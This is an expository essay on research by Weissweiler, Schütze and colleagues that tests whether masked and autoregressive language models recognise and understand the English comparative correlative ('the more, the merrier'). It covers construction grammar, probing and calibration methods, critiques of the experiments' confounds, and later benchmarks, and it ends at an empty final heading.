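# Leonie Weissweiler and Hinrich Schütze on testing language models with construction grammar

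## What is the comparative correlative, and why test language models on it?

"The better your syntax, the better your semantics" is an example of the comparative correlative, an English sentence pattern of the form "the X-er ..., the Y-er ...", which says that one thing varies with another. A reader recognises that the two halves, each opening with "the" and a comparative, belong together. The reader also understands that if your syntax (the way you arrange words) gets better, your semantics (what the words mean) will get better too.

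In *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022) asked whether language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict words, can recognise the comparative correlative and use its meaning. They reported that the models they tested could recognise it but could not use its meaning.

### Constructions and rules

The study starts from construction grammar, a family of linguistic theories that describe a language as a network of constructions. A construction is a stored pairing of a form with a meaning, and it can be almost any size. The word "banana" is one. The idiom "give the devil his due" is longer but just as fixed, and a speaker has to learn its meaning whole. "Jog someone's memory" leaves a slot open for the person. The comparative correlative leaves nearly everything open except the two instances of "the" and the comparatives.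 The ditransitive construction is at the abstract end, with no fixed words, only a subject, a verb and two objects, as in "He baked her a muffin". The verb "bake" by itself involves only a cook and some food, so the pattern supplies the meaning that the muffin is for her. *Explaining pretrained language models' understanding of linguistic structures using construction grammar* (Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023), the extended journal version of the study, takes this scale from the linguist Adele Goldberg.

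Goldberg's best-known argument for abstract constructions concerns sentences like "She sneezed the foam off the cappuccino". The verb "sneeze" does not normally take an object or describe moving something. It is more economical to say that the pattern itself means "cause to move" than to add a special sense to the dictionary entries for "sneeze", "laugh" ("They laughed him off the stage"), and every other verb a speaker might use this way. Weißweiler (2025) retells this argument and the history of the theory in *Computational Approaches to Construction Grammar and Morphology*, a doctoral thesis that uses the German spelling of Weissweiler's name.

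That history is largely one of opposition to generative grammar, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded. Generative grammarians separate the lexicon, a list of words with their meanings, from the grammar, a set of general rules for combining them. Further principles determine a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its words and the way the rules combine them. Linguists call this kind of meaning compositional.

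This theory explains how people can understand sentences they have never heard before, and it includes a proposal about how children learn language. Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out the structure of a language from scratch, so they must be born knowing some of it. In one influential version of the theory, all languages share a fixed set of principles and differ only in the settings of certain parameters, so children have comparatively little to learn.

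Construction grammarians reply with examples that the rules do not seem to cover. It is hard to see which general rule would produce the effect of "let alone" on the rest of the sentence in "she doesn't eat fish, let alone meat". Someone who says "What's this fly doing in my soup?" wants to know why the fly is there, not what it is doing. In the conference talk *Constructions All the Way Down*, Weissweiler (2024) adds "think twice", which means to hesitate, not to think a second time. On learning, the reply rests partly on experiments described by Goldberg, in which children quickly picked up invented constructions from examples, without anyone correcting the ones they might have overextended.

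Chomsky's followers and construction grammarians both accept that such patterns exist. Chomsky's followers treat them as a periphery around a rule-governed core, while construction grammarians see no sharp break between the two and would describe the core in the same terms. Construction grammar has unsolved problems of its own. Any real sentence contains several constructions, and Weißweiler concedes that nobody has fully specified how they interact. Inventories of constructions are also small. Of the national collections surveyed in the thesis, only the Russian one had more than 500 entries.

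The experiments do not depend on which theory of grammar is right. Weißweiler points out that a generative grammarian could have carried them out just as well. English speakers know what "the more, the merrier" means, however that knowledge is explained, and researchers can test whether a language model handles the phrase as they do.

### The grammar of "the more, the merrier"

"The more, the merrier" is a minimal example of the comparative correlative. Fuller examples are "The longer the bake, the browner the colour" and "The more she practiced, the better she became". The construction has two clauses, each starting with "the" and a comparative, which may end in "-er", use "more", or be irregular like "better". The verb "be" can drop out, as it does in both clauses of the baking example, and so can the future "will".

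The word "the" is ordinarily an article that introduces a noun phrase, as in "the cat". In the comparative correlative, it goes with the comparative and has a function that it has nowhere else in this form. The linguist Marcel den Dikken calls it a "degree word". Thomas Hoffmann and colleagues call it "fixed material", a label that barely classifies it.

The first clause expresses an independent variable and the second a dependent one. Weissweiler and colleagues distinguish two readings. On the conditional reading, the baking sentence means that if the bake is longer, the colour will be browner. On the temporal reading, the sentence about practice means that over time she practiced more and also became better. Speakers usually imply both readings at once. None of the words in these sentences means "if" or "depends on", so a reader who knew every word but had never met the pattern would have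 no obvious way to work out how the two clauses are related.

Syntacticians disagree about many aspects of the comparative correlative. Taylor's (2013) doctoral thesis on the pattern across languages, *Constructions and the Curious Case of the Comparative Correlative*, lists some of the open questions: how the two clauses relate, which verb is the main one, and what "the" is. Taylor knows of no evidence that any language lacks comparative correlatives.

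Much of the construction is regular. Culicover and Jackendoff (1999), in *The view from the periphery*, observed that the whole construction can sit inside a larger sentence, as an ordinary clause can ("I think that the more you eat, the fatter you get"). Each half also contains an ordinary long-distance dependency, a link between a phrase at the front of a clause and the later position where it belongs. In "the more books she says she has read", the phrase "more books" is the object of "read", just as "which books" is in "which books does she say she has read?" But the connection between the halves is unusual. Culicover and Jackendoff held that in syntax the halves stand side by side, with neither inside the other. Yet on the conditional reading the first half functions as an "if" clause, which English normally marks as subordinate, so the syntax doesn't match the meaning in the way a general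 rule would predict.

Den Dikken, a generative linguist, argued in 2005 that the construction poses no problem for an approach based on principles and parameters. He proposed that the first clause is a kind of free relative, the type of clause found in "whatever you eat". Abeillé and Borsley (2008), in *Comparative correlatives and parameters*, objected that his proposal seems to explain some properties of the first clause but not the same properties in the second. They also said that he ignored the construction's idiosyncrasies and provided no real analysis. There are other formal accounts, including Taylor's, so generative grammar can describe the comparative correlative. It is still an open question whether general principles can explain all its peculiarities, or whether linguists have to state some of them separately, as they do the meanings of words.

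### Looking inside a language model

The 2022 study used masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Given "how are ___ doing today", such a model should assign a high probability to "you". BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is the classic example, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa are improved versions of it. All three are small compared with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in 2020. The larger of the two original BERT models has 340 million, and the largest DeBERTa has 1.5 billion.

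GPT-3 belongs to the other main type, the autoregressive language model, which learns to predict each word from the words before it. So does OPT, a family of models from Meta that Weissweiler and colleagues added in the journal version. An autoregressive model gives a probability to a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each one given everything to its left:

$$P(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

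Researchers usually convert this into perplexity, $2^{-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 P(w_1, \ldots, w_n)}$, which corrects for sentence length. A lower perplexity means the sentence is more predictable under the model.

(Strictly, both types work with tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.)

Both types of model represent words as lists of numbers called embeddings. A series of layers then updates each word's embedding with information from other words in the sentence. The embedding of "the" may therefore start out the same in every sentence but end up quite different in "the more, the merrier" and "the cat". A masked model uses information from both directions, while an autoregressive model uses only the words to the left, so its embedding of "more" in "the more, the merrier" contains no information about "merrier".

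Nobody can read an embedding directly, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes embeddings as input and predicts some property of the word or sentence. If the probe does well on new sentences, the embeddings must contain information about that property. The probe has to be small because a powerful classifier might learn the task itself, with little information from the model. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to predict words. Checking this requires a behavioural test, which gives the model a text and looks at its predictions.

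Both kinds of test work best with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. "This thesis is great" and "This thesis are great" differ only in whether the verb agrees with the subject, so a model that gives the first a higher probability has presumably learned something about agreement. Researchers can easily generate thousands of such pairs automatically. Weißweiler suspects this is one reason tests of language models have focused so heavily on formal grammar, and worries that the phenomena that fit neatly into pairs are also the easiest for models to learn. If so, good scores on these tests would overstate the models' abilities.

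The comparative correlative is an attractive remedy. Linguists have described it in great detail; *The the… the… construction*, an article on its readings, cites more than a dozen earlier treatments in its opening paragraph. Its repeated "the" and its comparatives make candidate sentences easy to find in a large collection of text. Its meaning comes from the pattern as a whole, so a model needs more than the meanings of the words to interpret it. However, it has no obvious minimal pairs, so the researchers had to build approximate ones.

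Another reason Weissweiler and colleagues chose the construction is that they hoped it would be difficult. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but failure on a deliberately hard case in one language is weak evidence of how well the same models handle ordinary English sentences, most of which have constructions that are easier to learn.

### The researchers and their questions

Leonie Weissweiler was a doctoral student at LMU Munich when the study appeared, supervised by Hinrich Schütze, who holds the chair of computational linguistics there. She defended her thesis in July 2024. *Research on Interpretable, Multilingual Language Models* (2026), an announcement from the research centre ScaDS.AI Dresden/Leipzig, lists exchange visits to Carnegie Mellon and Princeton during her doctorate, postdoctoral posts at the University of Texas at Austin and at Uppsala, and an assistant professorship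 at Leipzig University from April 2026.

The journal version lists each person's contribution. Weissweiler and Valentin Hofmann designed the original research question and worked out the linguistic background, the motivation and the details of the syntax experiments. Weissweiler and Abdullatif Köksal designed the semantics experiments. Schütze was the main advisor to the other three and gave guidance throughout. According to the thesis, Weissweiler also implemented and ran the experiments and wrote the first draft. Hofmann, who took his doctorate at Oxford and LMU Munich, has since become a junior professor at LMU, according to MCML (2026), a Munich centre for machine learning. Köksal was a doctoral student at Munich and Cambridge, with Schütze as one of two advisors, according to Underline's short biography, *Abdullatif Köksal*.

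The four describe their work as the first comprehensive study of how well language models recognise and understand a construction in this sense. They also list two methods among their contributions. The first tests whether models recognise a pattern that is hard to test with minimal pairs. The second tests understanding and borrows from calibration, which divides the probability a model gives an answer by the probability it gives that answer when the useful context is removed.

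The experiments test whether a language model can do two things that a reader does with a sentence like "The better your syntax, the better your semantics". The first is to tell a comparative correlative from a sentence that merely looks like one. The second is to draw a conclusion from it, such as working out who is faster when told that the stronger you are, the faster you are, and that Terry is stronger than John.

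## Can the models recognise the construction's form?

A researcher can make a minimal pair for verb agreement by changing one word, but no change that simple works for the comparative correlative. Removing the first word of "The more she practiced, the better she became" removes the construction, but it also makes the sentence abnormal English, and a model could reject it for that reason alone. A fair comparison needs an acceptable sentence that has the same words but lacks the construction, and there is no obvious way to produce one. As imperfect substitutes, Weissweiler and colleagues used artificial sentences that differ only in word order and real sentences from the web that look like the construction.

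### The same words in another order

The sentences in each artificial pair use the same words in different orders, which is possible because they contain numbers and verbs that can appear with or without an object. "The harder the two cats fight" is half of a comparative correlative, in which "two" modifies "cats", "harder" describes the fighting, and "fight" has no object. In the reordered version, "The harder two fight the cats", the researchers intend "the harder two" as a noun phrase, like "the older two", and "the cats" as the object of "fight". Each full sentence joins two halves of the same kind.

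The researchers generated the sentences with a context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace symbols with words or further symbols until only words remain. Some rules add distracting phrases, such as "Nowadays" or "I recently read in a really interesting book that" at the start of a sentence. Either half may end with a time or a place, and an interruption such as "without a pause" may come between them. The resulting sentences are nonsense, including one that begins "The flatter the fourteen lions push" and ends with sixteen deer burning under a roof. Positive and negative sentences can contain the same distracting phrases, so these make the task harder without giving away the answer.

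The training and test sentences have separate core vocabularies, each with ten nouns, ten verbs, ten comparatives and ten numbers. The training sentences use nouns such as "lions" and "pandas" and the numbers from twelve to twenty-one, while the test sentences use nouns such as "cats" and "alligators" and the numbers from two to eleven. A probe that passes the test has therefore learned something that carries over to new words. Many of the distracting phrases appear in both sets, but this matters little because they don't distinguish positive from negative sentences.

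### Sentences from the web

The artificial sentences cover only one narrow type of comparative correlative. For variety, Weissweiler and colleagues also searched C4, a huge collection of web text. They used software to label every word's part of speech, then looked for sentences in which "the" plus a comparative occurs twice. The search found real examples, such as "She thinks the more water she drinks the better her skin looks", and lookalikes, such as "Subtract the smaller from the larger".

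Reading thousands of sentences one by one would have taken too long. The researchers noticed that sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech were nearly always all positive or all negative, so they labelled the sequences instead. This gave them 9,710 positive and 533 negative sentences. They also kept the sequences in the training set out of the test set, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising them.

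### The probe and its results

For each layer of a model, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all the words in a sentence and trained a logistic regression on the result. This is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in the averaged embedding $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ by a learned weight, adds everything up, and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{h}} + b)}}$$

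A probe might identify the construction from sentence length or position alone, so the researchers controlled for four features: the length of the sentence, where the construction starts, where its second half starts, and the distance between the halves. For each feature they built a separate dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences at every value. They trained the probe only on the lowest quarter of the range and tested it on all of it. If sentences ran from 10 to 50 words, the probe would train on those of 10 to 20 words and be tested on all lengths. For each value there were 1,000 artificial sentences but only ten training and five test sentences from the corpus, so the corpus scores at any single length are noisy.

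On the artificial sentences, probes separated the two classes from the third layer onwards in the large versions of all three models. DeBERTa was nearly perfect, followed by RoBERTa and then BERT. In the earlier layers of BERT and RoBERTa, accuracy fell as sentences got longer, as one would expect of a probe trained on short ones. In the last few layers, accuracy rose with sentence length. Weissweiler and colleagues suggest that these layers may deal more with meaning, which could interfere more in short sentences, but they did not test this.

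The models ranked in the same order on the corpus sentences, and all of them reached at least 80% from the middle layers on. From the fifth layer on, scores were generally lower than on the artificial sentences. According to the abstract of the journal version, OPT, the autoregressive family, also recognises the structure, but the form experiments in the article cover only BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

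### What did the probe detect?

The artificial classes differ only in word order, and always in the same way. In every positive sentence, "the" comes directly before a number ("the two cats"), which never happens in a negative one. A few lines of code that checked for this would score 100% without any information about comparatives. The journal version describes the set-up as having "no surface patterns indicating positive/negative classes", which is hard to reconcile with the grammar it prints. The probe received only averaged embeddings, so its success does show that the models' layers record how words are arranged, but not that they record anything specific to the comparative correlative.

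There is also some doubt about whether the negative sentences lack the construction. In a footnote, Weissweiler and colleagues concede that "two" could be the whole subject of "The harder two fight the cats", with "the harder" still belonging to a comparative correlative. They call this reading very improbable, but they seem to dismiss it too quickly. One test sentence pairs "the longer seven shoot the women" with "the faster ten strike the mice". Taking "longer" and "faster" to describe the shooting and striking is at least as natural as imagining a longer seven and a faster ten. The intended reading also makes the sentence just two main clauses run together. The probe would probably do well on either reading, since the positive and negative sentences differ in word order on both, but it might then be separating two kinds of comparative correlative.

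The corpus sentences have a different weakness. Probes did better than chance on them even in the first layers, where embeddings contain little beyond the words themselves, so the vocabulary must reveal part of the answer. A score of 80% is weaker evidence that a model recognises the construction's form if the words alone would already give a score well above 50%.

Later work on a different construction shows how to control for this. Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, studied phrases like "day to day" and lookalikes such as "sticking plastic to plastic". They had the same trouble finding minimal pairs. A classifier given only fixed word vectors for the nouns, which are the same in every sentence, scored about 68%, while probes on BERT passed 90% by the fifth layer. When the researchers gave the nouns arbitrary labels, accuracy fell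 to about chance, so the probe could not simply learn any labelling. They also scrambled the test phrases, turning "room to room" into "to room room". Probes on the earliest layers often accepted the scrambled versions, but those on later layers mostly rejected them.

These controls make it more plausible that the 2022 probes also picked up more than vocabulary, but they do not show whether the extra information concerns the construction or just ordinary syntax. Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026) point out in *'Layer su Layer'*, an Italian follow-up, that the English lookalikes differ in sentence structure from the real examples, so a probe might need only general syntactic information to tell them apart. The same objection applies to the C4 sentences. In "Subtract the smaller from the larger", each "the" introduces an ordinary noun phrase, so a model that represented noun phrases well could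 distinguish the sentence from a comparative correlative without a separate category for the construction.

In the journal version, Weissweiler and colleagues added a warning that neither of their datasets is perfect and that logistic regression probes "are not robust to such confound variables".

### Probing for constructions that don't exist

A more radical criticism is that this kind of probe would confirm almost any hypothesis. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, collected 100 English sentences for each of five basic clause types, such as passives and double objects. They averaged the embeddings from the last two layers of Pythia 1.4b, a small autoregressive model, and trained logistic regressions to tell the five types apart. Scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

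They then used a clustering algorithm to split each type into two groups between which linguists would see no grammatical difference. "We all know that John Kerry served in Vietnam" fell into one, and a sentence beginning "We all know that the market share of the railways" into the other. Yet probes distinguished the invented groups with scores of 0.93 to 0.99, higher than the scores for the real constructions. (In one case, the algorithm found only one group, so there was nothing to test.) Separately, Dunn and Eida asked GPT-4 to pick out examples of constructions with made-up names, such as the "Pristine Exemplar construction". It grouped sentences of a single type with more than 90% consistency, whatever the name.

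Dunn and Eida conclude that the models have "hallucinated" constructions and that probing suffers from confirmation bias. The first conclusion goes too far. The clustering algorithm formed its groups from the same embeddings that the probe then received, and it divides them with a flat boundary, which logistic regression is good at finding, so high scores were close to guaranteed. In the 2022 study, the grammar that generated the artificial sentences determined their labels, and people labelled the corpus sentences by their part-of-speech sequences. Neither set of labels came from the embeddings, so nothing guaranteed that a probe could recover them.

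The second conclusion holds in a weaker form. A simple probe can find many distinctions in embeddings, whether or not they match anything a linguist would call a construction. A good score therefore can't establish that a model treats the comparative correlative as a unit. It would help to know whether the distinction the probe finds affects what the model does.

### From information to prediction

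A probe can't settle this question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that some of the information in a layer may just be left over from earlier processing.

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, show that a component can track grammar closely without being essential to a model's grammatical predictions. They studied four attention heads, components that pass information between words, in the small version of GPT-2. These four reliably link verbs to their subjects. To test whether GPT-2 relies on them to work out the subject, Timkey and Linzen forced all four to link the verb to the wrong noun, for instance to "window" in "The woman by the window is". If the heads controlled the model's predictions, it should then have given "dusty" a higher probability than "amused" as the next word. On a scale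 where 1 means that the predictions fit the true subject and 0 that they fit the wrong noun, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. The test covers just 48 sentences and one small model.

Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, avoided the problem by not using probes. They hid a word in a sentence and looked at which words RoBERTa-large predicted in its place. If a construction requires a particular word, the model should give that word a high probability. In comparative correlatives, RoBERTa strongly predicted "the".

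The comparatives are a more interesting case because the construction requires a type of word there, not a specific one. Rozner and colleagues hid 99 comparatives, one at a time, and collected the model's most likely replacements until these made up 98% of the probability. For 95 of the 99, every replacement was a comparative. For three more, comparatives made up over 99%, and for the last, in "The higher up the nicer!", they made up 86%. This is much better evidence that RoBERTa uses the construction's form than the probe provides, because it comes from the model's own predictions.

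The method can also reveal knowledge that probes miss. In "It was so big that it fell over", the size causes the fall, but in "I was so certain that I saw you", the certainty doesn't cause the seeing. Zhou, Weissweiler, Schütze and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger models could not reliably tell such sentences apart, with probes scoring between 68% and 87%. Only the causal type requires the word "so", and Rozner and colleagues correctly classified 272 of 277 sentences using only RoBERTa's probability for that word. They had corrected or set aside six doubtful examples, but the score is still 96% if all six are counted as errors.

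A predictable word does not prove that a construction is present. Rozner and colleagues note that RoBERTa gives "hardware" a probability of 92% in a sentence about going to the hardware store to buy a hammer, simply because the sentence mentions a hammer. They also did not hide words in lookalikes of the comparative correlative, such as "Subtract the ___ from the larger", where a comparative is also a likely filler. Their test therefore shows that RoBERTa follows the pattern, but not that it distinguishes the pattern from its lookalikes. The 2022 probe did test that distinction, but with all the problems described above. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

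Models also don't seem to need much text to learn the form. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, repeated the test on models from a competition that limits training to 10 or 100 million words. Children probably encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while RoBERTa was trained on about 30 billion. RoBERTa-large gave "the" an average probability of 98.9% in comparative correlatives, and BERT-large 98.0%. GPT-BERT, the competition's winner, reached 91.6% when trained on 100 million words and 85.8% when trained on 10 million. In both versions, more than 96% of the predictions for the comparative's position were comparatives. The weakest model, also trained on 10 million words, scored only about 31% on each measure.

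## Can the models use the construction's meaning?

A model that correctly predicts the words of a comparative correlative may still be unable to work out what follows from it. Weissweiler and colleagues tested this with small inference problems. One begins with "The stronger you are, the faster you are" and "The weaker you are, the slower you are", then states that Terry is stronger than John, and ends with "Therefore, Terry will be ___ than John". The model passes if it gives "faster" a higher probability than "slower" in the blank.

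The sentence about being weaker and slower puts both adjectives in the text, since a model could otherwise succeed by repeating the only candidate. It doesn't affect the right answer. The researchers combined 20 adjectives, their opposites and 33 names to generate 144,800 sentences.

### Checking for shortcuts

Language models tend to repeat recent words, and in the item above the wrong answer, "slower", is nearest to the blank. Weissweiler and colleagues therefore made a second version with the first two sentences swapped, which puts "faster" nearest.

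A model might also give "faster" a high probability in any context because the word is common. To test for this, they swapped the two adjectives, so that the item begins "The stronger you are, the slower you are" and the right answer becomes "slower". (The printed template for this version compares a person with themselves, presumably by mistake.) In another version they swapped the names Terry and John, in case a model associates certain names with certain adjectives.

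For each change, the researchers counted decision flips, the items on which a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A model that used the construction's meaning would be right every time and never flip. A model that always answered "faster" would be right in one version of the adjective swap and wrong in the other. Its accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing, but it would flip on every item.

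The conference version of the study gives these results, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, order reversed | Flips when the adjectives are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.7 | 64.6 | 75.7 |
| BERT-large | 36.9 | 67.2 | 73.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 61.6 | 52.8 | 76.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.7 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| DeBERTa-base | 49.7 | 49.8 | 99.7 |
| DeBERTa-large | 50.9 | 51.4 | 94.8 |
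| DeBERTa-XL | 47.7 | 49.3 | 89.3 |
| DeBERTa-XXL | 47.3 | 48.7 | 82.1 |

BERT-large does badly when the wrong adjective is nearer the blank and much better when the right one is, and its average score is close to chance. For DeBERTa-base, which adjective is nearer makes almost no difference. But it almost always gives the same adjective, whichever one the item pairs with "stronger", so swapping the adjectives changes whether nearly every answer is right. Changing the names does this for only 1% to 4% of answers in all the models.

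To remove these biases, Weissweiler and colleagues turned to calibration, dividing by each adjective's average probability in five similar contexts that lacked the information needed to answer:

$$P_c(a \mid S_b) = \frac{P(a \mid S_b)}{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(a \mid C_i)}$$

Here $a$ is the adjective, $S_b$ is the item and $C_1$ to $C_5$ are the five contexts. Suppose a model gives "slower" a probability of 0.3 and "faster" 0.2. If it gives them 0.3 and 0.1 without the useful information, the calibrated scores are 1 and 2, so the calibrated answer is "faster".

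The researchers removed the information in three ways. They deleted both comparative correlatives, asked about two people the item hadn't mentioned, or changed the adjective in the comparison, so that Terry might be taller than John instead of stronger. The last two methods keep the comparative correlatives, so they should correct for recency as well as for common words. Each method reduced some of the biases, but none did so for every model. Weissweiler and colleagues concluded that calibrated accuracy was still close to 50% and that no model performed clearly above chance.

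### Was every model at chance?

The conclusion is wrong about RoBERTa-large. In the conference version's own tables, when calibrated with new adjectives, the model scored 69.5% on the original items, 77.8% with the sentences in reverse order and 69.2% with the adjectives swapped, all well above 50%.

The flips make the result more striking. Swapping the adjectives still flipped 57.27% of RoBERTa-large's calibrated answers, which sounds bad. Weissweiler and colleagues do not work out how often the model was right in both versions of an item, but their figures determine it. Adding the two accuracies counts each item that was right in both versions twice and each flipped item once. The share that was right in both is therefore

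$$\frac{69.53 + 69.23 - 57.27}{2} \approx 40.7\%$$

Only about 2% were wrong in both versions. On the 57% that flipped between right and wrong, RoBERTa-large gave the same adjective both times. When swapping the adjectives did change its answer, it was right in both versions about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A preference for the first sentence can't explain this. That sentence contains the right adjective in both versions, but accuracy was even higher when it came second.

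BERT-large did much worse by the same calculation. Before calibration, it was never right in both versions of an item, and it was wrong in both on 27% of the items. The wrong adjective is nearer the blank in both versions, so whenever BERT-large's answer changed between them, it was repeating the most recent candidate.

RoBERTa-large's result is the best from eight models and three calibration methods, and the researchers may have helped it by choosing their adjectives from RoBERTa's vocabulary. Still, the result doesn't look like a fluke. When calibrated with new names instead of new adjectives, RoBERTa-large was right in both versions of 33% of the items and wrong in both versions of 2%. RoBERTa-base, calibrated with new adjectives, was right in both for 25% and wrong in both for 0.1%.

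A more serious problem is that RoBERTa may only be linking adjectives that share a sentence. "Faster" appears alongside "stronger", and Terry is stronger, so "faster" becomes more likely. A model could do this without representing that speed depends on strength. To test this, one could replace the comparative correlatives with sentences like "The stronger team met the faster team", which contain the same pairs of adjectives but do not support the inference. If RoBERTa still favoured "faster", the construction would have contributed nothing. So although some of the models beat chance, Weissweiler and colleagues can still defend their more cautious statement that they found no evidence of understanding.

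These results are harder to check in the journal version because two of its tables disagree. In the original order, DeBERTa-base scores 49.7% in one table and 41.6% in the next, and DeBERTa-XL scores 47.7% in one and 67.2% in the next. The second table also omits DeBERTa-XXL, and it gives an impossible figure of 78.3% for how often the calibrated RoBERTa-large flips when the adjectives are swapped. Every flip involves one wrong answer, and a model with accuracies of 69.5% and 69.2% makes only enough errors to flip on about 61% of items. The conference tables agree with each other to within a tenth of a percentage point, so theirs are the figures to use. If the journal's numbers for DeBERTa-XL were correct, they would further weaken the claim that no model beat chance, since they put it at 77% to 78% after calibration with new adjectives.

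### Larger models and the word "less"

For the journal version, Weissweiler and colleagues repeated the experiment with several sizes of OPT. An autoregressive model cannot use the words after a blank, so they compared the perplexity of two complete texts instead. Both texts start from the premises that the stronger you are, the faster you are, and that Terry is stronger than John. The first ends with the conclusion that Terry will be faster than John, and the second with the conclusion that John will be faster than Terry. OPT passes if the first text has the lower perplexity. Both conclusions use the same words, so this version doesn't need the extra sentence with the opposite adjectives.

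OPT might still favour one conclusion in every context, perhaps because of the names. The researchers therefore matched each item with another in which John is the stronger one. They counted a match as correct ($C$) if OPT was right both times, incorrect ($I$) if it was wrong both times, and inconclusive ($N$) if it was right only once. From these counts they calculated accuracy and what they call name bias:

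$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{C + I} \qquad \text{name bias} = \frac{N}{C + I + N}$$

Accuracy was nearly perfect at every model size except 1.3 billion parameters, and name bias fell as the models got larger. But the researchers noticed that the names in every correct conclusion come in the same order as in the comparison before it, Terry and then John, so OPT could have succeeded by repeating that order.

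They then changed the comparison to "Terry is less strong than John", which reverses the names in the right answer, since John will now be faster than Terry. The scores, which Weissweiler and colleagues show only in a chart, were roughly inverted, and OPT went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. They argue that this could not have happened if the models had understood the construction.

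That doesn't follow, because a model that understood the construction perfectly but treated "less strong" as "stronger" would also get nearly every item wrong. This is plausible, since the same article cites earlier work by Nora Kassner and Schütze as evidence that language models could not handle negation. A simple control would have been to ask OPT whether John is stronger than Terry when Terry is less strong than John, which involves "less" but not the comparative correlative. Another would have been to reverse the names without using "less", as in "Compared with John, Terry is stronger". Without controls like these, neither the high scores nor the low ones are evidence of whether OPT understood the construction.

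### Missing comparisons

Neither version of the study includes a control with a plain conditional, such as "If you are stronger, you are faster". This is surprising, because Weissweiler and colleagues themselves paraphrase the comparative correlative with "if". A model that also failed with "if" would have trouble with this kind of inference in general, so its failure with the comparative correlative would be little evidence about whether it understands the construction.

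They defend the difficulty of the task by comparing it to LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. GPT-2 did well on LAMBADA at sizes similar to those of the masked models. But a model can often finish a passage without applying a general statement to particular people, which is the hard part of their task.

They also didn't test people on the items. People might not all give the expected answer, because it doesn't strictly follow. "The stronger you are, the faster you are" can mean that anyone who gets stronger gets faster. On that reading, Terry could be stronger than John and still slower, if John started out faster.

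Later evidence suggests that people draw the inference anyway. In *CxMP*, Oba and Sugawara (2026) reused the design for a benchmark of about 43,000 pairs covering nine constructions. In one comparative correlative, the harder you work, the stronger you become, and one person works harder than another. The question is which of them becomes stronger. Three native English speakers judged each of 896 sample items, and the majority chose the intended answer on 96.65% of them. On the 112 comparative correlatives, the majority was always right, and all three agreed on 92%. The 2022 items asked for an adjective and often combined adjectives oddly, so these results aren't a human score on those items, but they do suggest that the basic inference is easy.

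### What CxMP adds

Oba and Sugawara tested many more models than the earlier study. In most cases, they checked whether the text with the right conclusion had a higher probability per token than the text with the wrong one. Small models trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters scored near chance across the benchmark. To see the effect of size, the researchers tested Pythia, a series of ten autoregressive models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Scores on most constructions began to rise at around 1.4 billion parameters, but scores on the comparative correlative and "let alone" improved substantially only in the larger models.

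Oba and Sugawara also compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with and without instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Tuning generally raised scores, but it lowered them on the comparative correlative and "let alone". GPT-5 interpreted most of the nine constructions accurately, while even Llama models with 70 billion parameters struggled with some. Oba and Sugawara report scores for individual constructions only in charts, so exact figures for the comparative correlative aren't available.

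RoBERTa-large, the strongest model in the 2022 test, also did well for its size. It scored 67.4% across all nine constructions, compared with 54.4% for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which was trained on about five times as much text. Oba and Sugawara suggest that masked models may benefit from using context on both sides of a word. This fits the recount above, although an overall score can't confirm it for one construction.

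The benchmark repeats the flaw that Weissweiler and colleagues found in their first OPT experiment. In every comparative correlative, the right answer is the person whose name comes first. Oba and Sugawara include versions with the names exchanged, but the right answer is still whichever name comes first. For most of the other constructions with two people, they ask questions with opposite answers, such as who gave a gift and who received it. A model that always picked the first name would get half of those questions wrong but score 100% on the comparative correlative. The gains in larger Pythia models could therefore come from a stronger tendency to repeat the first name, and the drop after instruction tuning could come from a weaker one.

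GPT-5's result is also not directly comparable with the other models' results. Oba and Sugawara used GPT-5 to write the example sentences, then had a language model, apparently GPT-5 again, check that each one matched its intended conclusion. They kept only the items that passed, which probably removed some that GPT-5 would have got wrong. They also could not obtain GPT-5's probabilities, so they asked it which of two texts was more likely, a different task from the one used for the other models.

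The benchmark is more informative about when models learn meaning. Oba and Sugawara tested two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, using versions its developers had published from different stages of training. After about 50 billion tokens, the models got roughly 80% of a standard grammar test right and improved little afterwards, but their CxMP scores kept rising until the end of training. Early on, their CxMP answers looked random. Later they seemed to rely on shortcuts such as choosing the nearest or first noun, and these biases declined as accuracy improved. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) also found that, for constructions like "let alone", models that eventually learned the meaning did so much later than the form.

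Finally, Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words of their items with invented ones, keeping endings such as "-ed". The scores of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters dropped markedly but stayed slightly above chance. This suggests that the model relies heavily on familiar words to work out who did what. But the experiment covered only four constructions, including the ditransitive, and left out the comparative correlative. That is a pity, because invented adjectives would solve one of the main problems of the 2022 test, which is that a model may favour an adjective just because it is common.

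### Tests of newer models

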